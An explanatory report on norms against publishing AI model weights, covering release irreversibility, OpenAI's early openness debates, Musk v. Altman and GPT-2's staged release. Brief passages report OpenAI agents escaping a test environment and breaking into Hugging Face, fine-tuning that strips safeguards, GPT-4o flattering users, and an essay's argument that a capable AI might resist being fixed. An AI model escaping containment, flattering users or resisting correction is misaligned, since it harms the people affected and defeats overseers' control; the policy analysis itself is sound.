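# Norms against publishing AI model weights: who withholds them, why OpenAI stopped releasing them, and whether competitors can keep to such a norm

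## What model weights are and why developers might agree not to publish them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model without the company that made it. Some developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish weights for anyone to download. Others, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their most capable models without publishing the weights. A norm against publishing weights would be an expectation among competing developers that none of them releases the weights of its most capable models. It would be enforced by disapproval, whether or not a law also prohibited publication.

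### Weights, training and access

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined in layers. The weights are numbers that record the strength of each connection between units. During training, software runs billions or trillions of examples, such as passages of text, through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The final weights are saved as a file. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

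Whoever holds that file can continue training the model from where the developer stopped. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes how the model behaves and needs far less data and computing power than the initial training. For instance, a hospital could fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a raw model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

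Most people never handle weights. They use a model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the provider's servers and get answers back. The provider can monitor, limit or shut off that traffic. It can also add safeguards against harmful use. Refusal training builds one such safeguard into the weights, but account monitoring and the filters that screen requests and answers operate outside them, so a person who downloads the model can use it without either.

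An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), and most developers of open-weight models keep those back. A fully open-source model comes with its weights, training code and data, under a licence that lets people use and change it freely. Meta's Llama models don't qualify, because Meta did not publish the training code and its licence has restrictions. For misuse, the weights matter more than the licence. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes that Meta's licence forbade.

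Developers can also offer structured access, which lets outsiders use or examine a model under the developer's control without receiving the weights. For example, a developer can let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, or let chosen researchers study it there.

### Why a release is hard to undo

Even a very large model makes a file of manageable size. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in two bytes, so the sum is short:

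- 1.5 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 3 billion bytes, or 3 gigabytes (GB)
- 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB)

The smaller file fits on a cheap memory stick, and the larger one fits on a single hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer the larger file in about four and a half hours. Storing each weight less precisely, in half a byte, would shrink that file to 500 GB but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

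Running the model is harder than copying it. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, but others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). Because this hardware requirement is a barrier for the largest models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect misuse mainly from well-resourced groups (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). They add that one such group can remove a model's safeguards and repost the modified model for everyone else.

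Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because so many people make copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If each download is one copy and 99.99% of a single month's copies disappeared, more than 300 would remain, and any of them could be copied and shared again.

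Removing a model from hosting sites deters casual users, as Bengio and colleagues observe, but it doesn't stop a determined person who already has the file. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, while a developer that withholds them can still publish them later.

### Norm, policy, self-interest and law

A developer that withholds its weights may be following a norm, its own policy, its commercial interest or a law. These can look the same from outside, but they differ in what would lead the developer to start publishing its weights.

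A company that sets its own rules for publishing weights can rewrite them whenever it wants. DeepSeek published such rules for its future releases on 3 December 2026. According to Liu Xiaojie's (刘晓洁) *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), it will compare each new model with the best open-weight and closed models in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model in any of these areas needs approval from an internal ethics committee before DeepSeek publishes its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through the website or API does not cover publishing its weights.

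Parallel self-interest means that several firms do the same thing because each profits from it separately. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models, and published weights would let anybody else sell the same service. In July 2026 both were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The warnings can still be sincere. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed by Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of these safety views are "very genuinely held" but also sees commercial considerations as a major factor.

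A closed developer's decision to withhold weights is weak evidence for a norm, because caution and commercial interest so often lead to the same choice. Withholding is stronger evidence when the developer loses money by it. DeepSeek won its following with free downloads, so withholding a model would probably hurt its business, but when it published its rules, it had not named any model it would withhold.

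A law binds a developer regardless of what its competitors think. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They have not stopped Chinese firms from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) judges that, as of August 2026, the government had yet to settle how to balance openness against control. Governments can also withdraw a rule in a single step. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

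Publishing a safety policy is an example of a norm among AI developers, though there is no such example involving weights. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first developer tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. Developers also face public disapproval. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. xAI failed despite being among METR's twelve, which shows that compliance with a norm can be superficial.

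Özcan and colleagues found no comparable, commonly adopted standard for when to publish weights as of July 2025, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. A norm could be conditional, applying only to models above a stated threshold of capability or risk. DeepSeek's rules would become roughly this kind of norm if its competitors adopted them and criticised anyone who did not.

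### The case for a norm

The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
2. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, and others can remove its safeguards.
3. Some capabilities of the most advanced ("frontier") models may help attackers more than defenders.
4. Few developers can train frontier models, so restraint by those few delays wide access to such capabilities.
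5. Developers can form a norm faster than governments can make a law.

These premises are meant to show that developers should expect one another to withhold the weights of models with such capabilities, at least for a time. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of the central claim. They argued that some highly capable models likely to arrive soon could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of releasing them openly, and that in that case developers should not do so, "at least not initially".

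Premises 1 and 2 are both factual. The copying arithmetic supports the first, and people who favour open models accept much of the second. Axios reports that they count it as a strength that no single company controls who uses a model or how. It is still unclear how much work it takes to remove a safeguard. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data seems to help. In one experiment described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this made a model over ten times more resistant to learning biological hazards later than safeguards added after training did. Casper and colleagues cite that result alongside another in which filtering failed on gpt-oss, and they conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the job laborious. Users also find prompts that get around closed models' refusals,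 but the developers of those models can respond. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists their options, from rate limits and revoked accounts to shutting the model down, none of which work on a downloaded copy.

Premise 3 is a judgement, and most of the disagreement is here. In its favour, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues record. Failing to rule something out is a long way from showing it, however. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* counters that hands-on expertise, laboratory access and materials limit such weapons more than text does. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that other people stand between a model and a catastrophe, among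 them the firms that sell synthetic DNA. (A related objection would count only marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do.)

Cybersecurity defenders also need capable models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get sufficiently capable frontier ones, according to a technology executive quoted in the Cybernews article *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. This counts against any version of premise 3 that treats attackers as the only beneficiaries, though one incident does not settle which side gains more overall. The balance probably differs by capability, and it can change over time. Tse and colleagues would set the threshold for release partly by how well a society can absorb the harm at the time.

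Premise 4 combines the fact that few developers can afford frontier training with the prediction that restraint will delay wider access. The number who can afford it has been growing, though. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights. For the prediction to hold, every developer near the frontier has to take part, because a single publisher is enough to give everyone access. If only some withhold their weights, the delay lasts until the best publisher catches up, which takes months by recent estimates. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may shorten the delay further, since a firm that withholds its weights can still sell the outputs. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to patch software or screen DNA orders.

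The evidence is mixed on whether norms form faster than laws (premise 5). Safety policies spread from one developer to twelve without any general legal duty to adopt them, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit as an informal path towards international rules. But fast adoption is poor evidence that a norm is strong, because a company gives up little by publishing a document and may lose its main attraction to customers by withholding a model. For this reason, Liu doubts that voluntary safety promises will always survive a conflict with commercial interests.

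### What the norm would cost

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion needs one more judgement: that the harm avoided is worth what people would lose.

Withholding weights would hurt outside research first, because some work on how models compute their answers requires the weights, which an API does not provide. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of its R1 model with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. A norm adopted for safety would therefore hinder some of the people who check whether models are safe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

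Withholding weights would also stop people from running models privately on their own machines. A clinic or law firm that runs a model itself does not have to send confidential records to another company, and a local copy works without an internet connection. Speakers of less widely used languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer has no commercial reason to do so.

The loss to competition is easier to measure. According to Cybernews, the bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models. A conditional norm would leave weaker models on the market, but customers would lose the cheap alternative at the capability level where few firms compete.

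The last drawback of withholding weights is that it may concentrate power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable acute harm if opened, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* treats concentration as a security problem, because closed systems can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a handful of them concentrates those blind spots. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that governments could interfere more easily with people's access to information if it all ran through a few providers.

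Structured access could restore some of the research that is lost when weights are withheld, if developers grant it to critics as well as friends. It does much less to limit developers' power, because they still decide who gets access and can change those decisions.

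## OpenAI's promise of openness and its founders' private doubts, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared one company would control AI. That fear is still a reason not to withhold weights. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On 11 December the founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer.

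### What the founders promised

In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) printed the passage the same day, so this is the original wording. Only the statement about patents was a firm promise, because encouraging researchers to publish did not commit OpenAI to releasing any particular result. The announcement did not mention model weights.

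OpenAI may have later removed a safety condition from its website. A day after the launch, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted OpenAI's hope, stated on the website, that AI would be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The page now reads "as possible", though the magazine may have misquoted the original.

Altman promised much more in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander (2015) quoted in part in *Should AI Be Open?*. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," Altman said. Taken literally, that would include model weights. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that if many people had AIs, those AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most humans restrain the bad ones, and that a single dominant AI was the greater danger.

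In private, the founders planned to be more selective about what they released. Their emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show that in June 2015 Altman proposed an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back, and Musk agreed. In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's reply discussed the corporate structure but didn't mention this rule. Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

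### Alexander's case against open AI

Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI risk, published his essay six days after the launch. He imagined a race between two developers. Dr. Good tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral skips the testing and would win if they started at the same time. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which she might get if the best researchers joined her team. If she publishes her work as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while she is still testing. Alexander concluded that openness means "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed" of AI research.

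The argument needs two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human intelligence to far above it within weeks or months. Alexander argued from evolution that a small further step in intelligence can make an enormous difference, since it took some twenty million years to get from animals with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He thought that once researchers had the basic principles, an AI might take that step just by running on a larger scale.

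He also assumes that a very capable AI would be hard to control. When Google Maps directs someone off a cliff, Google fixes the program. A much more intelligent system might resist the fix, so its developers would have to find the fault beforehand, and publication would leave them no time to look for it.

Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly, because people would then have many roughly equal AIs and time to adjust them. But he doubted that a monopoly would be so terrible in that case, since governments can break up companies. A company could get too far ahead for its government to stop it only if its AI improved very quickly, and then there would be little time to give everyone else AIs.

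Alexander has since given up part of this. In a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he explained that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had expected AI to consist of algorithms, so that anyone with a leaked copy could become a frontier developer. This explanation only partly fits the essay. Alexander had given Dr. Amoral a supercomputer, so he knew hardware mattered, but he assumed careless developers would have enough of it.

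The correction matters because the essay argued against publishing methods. People who download a model can use it and fine-tune it, but few could afford to train a more capable successor. The case against publishing weights therefore has to rely more on the risk of misuse, and Alexander now describes himself as neutral on that question. He expects criminals to use open-weight models for hacking, but expects governments to react before the damage becomes catastrophic.

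### The emails of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might make the world more dangerous, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The thread, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), contains no reply to him. DeepMind was competing with OpenAI for researchers, so Hassabis also had a business reason to object.

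Musk forwarded the email within minutes to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever did not dispute the essay's logic. He wrote that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

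The remark about recruitment is easy to believe, because OpenAI could not attract researchers on pay alone. Brockman told Musk that February that new staff received $175,000 in salary and a $125,000 bonus. Wojciech Zaremba, a founding researcher, had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory.

The emails are strong evidence that, about three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director expected it to become less open, and that his stated reason was safety. Together with Altman's messages from 2015, they also make it hard to argue that the founders had all agreed to release everything forever. Musk's intent is less certain, because his "Yup" answered several claims at once and he may not have weighed each one. Neither man discussed how close to advanced AI OpenAI should be before it became less open, or who would decide. They wrote about "the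 science" and didn't mention weights. An email from 2016 also can't establish why OpenAI withheld particular models years later, when it had products to sell.

The founders disclosed some of these doubts. In March 2016 a fact-checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved it with "Sounds good". On an undated mission page, OpenAI promised never to keep information private for private benefit, but said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The page lists a staff of 60, and OpenAI had 55 in July 2017, so the page probably dates from later that year.

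### Bostrom on openness and racing

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was the first long academic treatment of the subject. Bostrom thanked Hassabis, among others, for comments. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights promptly. He also considered openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but did not list weights, which suggests that few people yet saw them as a separate issue.

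Bostrom expected openness to do good in the short run. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so free release lets more people use what already exists. Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers build their reputations by publishing. Over a somewhat longer period, one laboratory that shares more probably speeds research up, but a norm or law that pushed every developer to share might slow it down, because companies invest less in ideas they cannot profit from. Bostrom did not settle the net effect of such a norm.

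His main worry was about the long run, when developers would be close to building AI more intelligent than humans. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developer has a smaller lead and so less time to take precautions. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready. A developer a year ahead could add it and stay in first place, but a developer one month ahead would be overtaken. Safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable would also use up some of a developer's lead. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

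On the other hand, openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which was the founders' argument. It also lets outsiders look for dangers that a developer's staff have convinced themselves don't exist. Bostrom took both points seriously. But many AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw, so having more of them would not necessarily make anyone safer. He judged a closer race between developers to be a serious drawback of openness when the aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and he favoured openness about safety techniques in particular.

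Who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. Bostrom illustrated this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas and that each researcher finds any one of them at a rate of *r* per year:

- A lone researcher finds a given idea within *y* years with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*.
- A group of *n* researchers finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), and all of them with probability *q*^*k*.
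- The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

With a rate of 0.1, one year and a group of ten, *p* is about 0.095 and *q* about 0.63. If three ideas are missing and everybody works in secret, the group is roughly 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If developers have published two of the three, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore helps small groups when ideas are scarce, but when computing power is scarce, free ideas most benefit whoever owns the most computers.

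Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, as Sutskever had proposed. This would bring the benefits of early openness and avoid the dangers of late openness, since the early results would have spread anyway by the time they mattered. But it weakens the best reason for being open, because a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI.

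Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people inside and outside the AI safety community disagreed about openness, and that many people feared concentrated power.

### The cost of computing and the 2018 Charter

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that computing power was the scarce resource. Sutskever told Musk in June that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips on a single experiment, so a competitive cluster had to be 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he asked to expand from 600 GPUs (the chips used for training) to 5,000, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's laboratories, had around 100,000. By Bostrom's reasoning, publishing ideas would help a competitor with that much computing power more than a small newcomer.

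The 5,000 chips would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run for a year. But Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially, and thought OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with less than $10 billion of hardware in total. AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI (2024) later put the requirement at billions of dollars per year. Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million, and its other donors together gave over $90 million. By OpenAI's account, Musk and the others agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it, and Musk left in February 2018.

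Sutskever had written about becoming less open a year before this, so the cost of computing did not give him the idea. That cost may still have hastened the change, because a company that needs billions from investors has a reason to sell what it makes. Security was also a concern. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and warned that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

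OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in the spring of 2018. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on 18 April, called it recent. OpenAI counted publishing most of its AI research among the public goods it provided, but added that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also said that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This division was similar to the one Bostrom had recommended.

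This made Sutskever's private expectation public policy. The Charter also states that OpenAI would need "substantial resources", but it gives only safety and security as reasons to publish less. In the Charter, OpenAI neither set a threshold at which it would stop publishing nor asked other developers to publish less, so the policy was not yet an attempt at a norm. OpenAI's one promise there about competitors was that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, which addressed racing but not publication.

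In the same year, 2018, OpenAI deleted its stated wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" from its tax filings (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

### Musk v. Altman

These emails are public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. On 5 March 2024 OpenAI published Sutskever's message and Musk's "Yup" to defend itself. It released more emails in December, and others came out through the court case. Early copies hid the name of the person who had sent Musk the essay, but a version from the 2026 trial identifies him as Hassabis. The opposing sides in the lawsuit chose much of what came out, and some passages are still blacked out, so a topic's absence from the emails proves little.

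Musk and OpenAI disagreed about what "open" had meant. According to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), Musk argued that the founders had set up an open, non-profit research organisation and that OpenAI had abandoned it for commercial interests. OpenAI answered that its mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI, and that Musk knew it. To OpenAI, openness meant spreading the benefits. A company can do this without publishing any weights, for instance through a free version of its AI, which in OpenAI's case hundreds of millions of people used every day.

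Musk's own emails from the time don't fully support either position. In April 2016 he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". He had already agreed that OpenAI could share less, which weakens his case. But free access through OpenAI's servers leaves OpenAI in control, which is what he had said he wanted to prevent.

The court never had to choose between these definitions. Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, both based on OpenAI's move from charity to profit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and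 dismissed the claims "as untimely", according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) points out that the jurors did not rule on the merits, so Savitt's claim goes further than their finding. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. In July, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

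## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had warned in its Charter that safety concerns would make it publish less. On 14 February 2019, it acted on that warning by announcing a language model called GPT-2 but publishing the weights of only the smallest of four versions. It released the other three over the next nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. Meanwhile, other developers had to decide whether to hold back similar models of their own.

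OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a few opening lines for several paragraphs. One of OpenAI's examples began with scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2's continuation introduced a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz and gave the unicorns four horns. Getting good text often took several attempts.

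### Four releases in nine months

| 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training text and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social effects and a draft sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

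(OpenAI's earlier figures for the three smaller versions were 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as its reason for withholding the full model. It also withheld the training data and training code. It had no release schedule at first, promising only to discuss the policy again in six months. In May it began calling the plan a "staged release", in which it would study the effects of each version before publishing the next.

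*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: fake news, emails impersonating real people, and automated abusive social media posts. People could already write all of these by hand, but a model might make them much cheaper to produce. The potential misusers ranged from curious amateurs and programmers who might build spam tools to state-backed groups with long-term plans.

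OpenAI also wanted to change how other developers behaved. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, held between 2019 and 2021. A senior OpenAI employee, whom he calls Cameron, recalled colleagues saying "don't release this before the midterms", the American elections of November 2018. Cameron later used the model to generate fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was alarmed at how good it was. But Cameron also called the decision to withhold the model symbolic, reasoning that if developers didn't practise withholding models now, they would not be ready when it mattered. In January 2019 Google researchers had listed writing "realistic, long articles" among the possible uses of a related model, and OpenAI wanted to frame the debate before anyone else released a similar model.

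### The research partners

OpenAI let four outside groups study the larger versions before releasing them to the public. Cornell University studied whether readers believed machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. The groups received a copy of the model, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. The interface was an early form of structured access.

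OpenAI set strict terms for its partners. They could use the model only for an approved project, could not pass it on or make money from it, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds, but the published summary of the agreement does not name anyone else to decide what those were. Partners had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

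Partners in such arrangements may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, so *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends letting a neutral board choose who gets early access. Solaiman and colleagues point out, however, that adding partners makes a leak more likely. A leak can end a staged release quickly. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer first offered it through a hosted service.

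### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran two surveys on whether people found GPT-2's news stories credible. In the first, they gave the model the opening of a *New York Times* article and selected the most readable continuations. Readers rated stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real *Times* articles.

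Choosing the best outputs by hand flatters a model, so the second survey, in October, left it out. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and scored how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10:

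- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, though the largest produced more stories with top marks. By August, OpenAI had therefore published a version about as convincing as the one it was still withholding. Readers often excused mistakes. Some suspected fake news, but nobody said that a machine had written the story. The survey's main weakness is that all the stories were generated from a single sentence on one subject.

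The results on detecting GPT-2's text were harder to interpret. OpenAI's simple detector from May used only the words and word pairs in a text. It was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest version and 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. When OpenAI had GPT-2 choose each word from the 40 most likely, which makes its text more predictable, the scores rose to 97% and 93%. The detector published in November, built by fine-tuning another language model, reached about 95% on the largest version. It needed roughly 70 words of text to be right 90% of the time.

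Even a detector with 95% accuracy would flag mostly human posts on a website where machine-written posts are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 posts came from a machine and the detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 95 machine posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. An attacker can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. In one test, detection accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that platforms would still need other clues, such as how quickly an account posts.

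The Middlebury researchers gave OpenAI the strongest reason for caution. They fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, then prompted each model with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The roughly 50 outputs per model mostly matched the vocabulary and ideology of the training texts, although text from the white-supremacist model briefly called for the destruction of Christianity. An existing detector missed most of the generated text. But it almost never flagged human writing, so a few flagged posts from one network would still be good grounds for suspicion.

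OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organised hate and disinformation campaigns. It saw people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse of GPT-2 and no clear sharing of malicious code. Those who discussed misuse seemed to know little about the technology, and by mid-May these discussions had declined. OpenAI could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing in private, though it knew several governments had experimented with the model.

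### Who copied GPT-2, and who held back

OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 only if nobody else published an equivalent. It had described its methods in its paper, and Shevlane estimates that the computing cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many research groups could afford.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news. They initially withheld the largest version from the public but, unlike OpenAI, published the training code. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, sent the largest version to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google.

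Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, using computing time from Google that he valued at $43,000. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The next day, Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, spoke to him about how propagandists might use such a model. Leahy partly accepted this concern but still leaned towards publishing.

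A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then made a different argument. He thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but developers would one day build far more dangerous systems and would by then need to be used to taking their time. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm. He told Shevlane that the usual rule among researchers was "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

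Leahy's decision to withhold his copy is the clearest case in the episode of someone accepting a norm, since no law or commercial interest stopped him. It is still a weak precedent, because persuading him took two personal conversations, one of them with an institute he admired, and he gave up less than he had thought, since his copy turned out to be much worse than the original.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, wanted to study GPT-2 but had not got access from OpenAI. They emailed some of the model's creators for technical advice and received no reply. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's six-month update, they published a full-size copy of the model, with 1.5 billion parameters. On most tests it fell between OpenAI's two largest versions. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but most of it went on nine further attempts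 that were no better than the first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make such a copy for under $10,000.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. Salesforce consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that was discussing publication norms with OpenAI, but the staff did not recommend releasing the model. The Grover team then published their largest version too, reasoning that similar models were already available.

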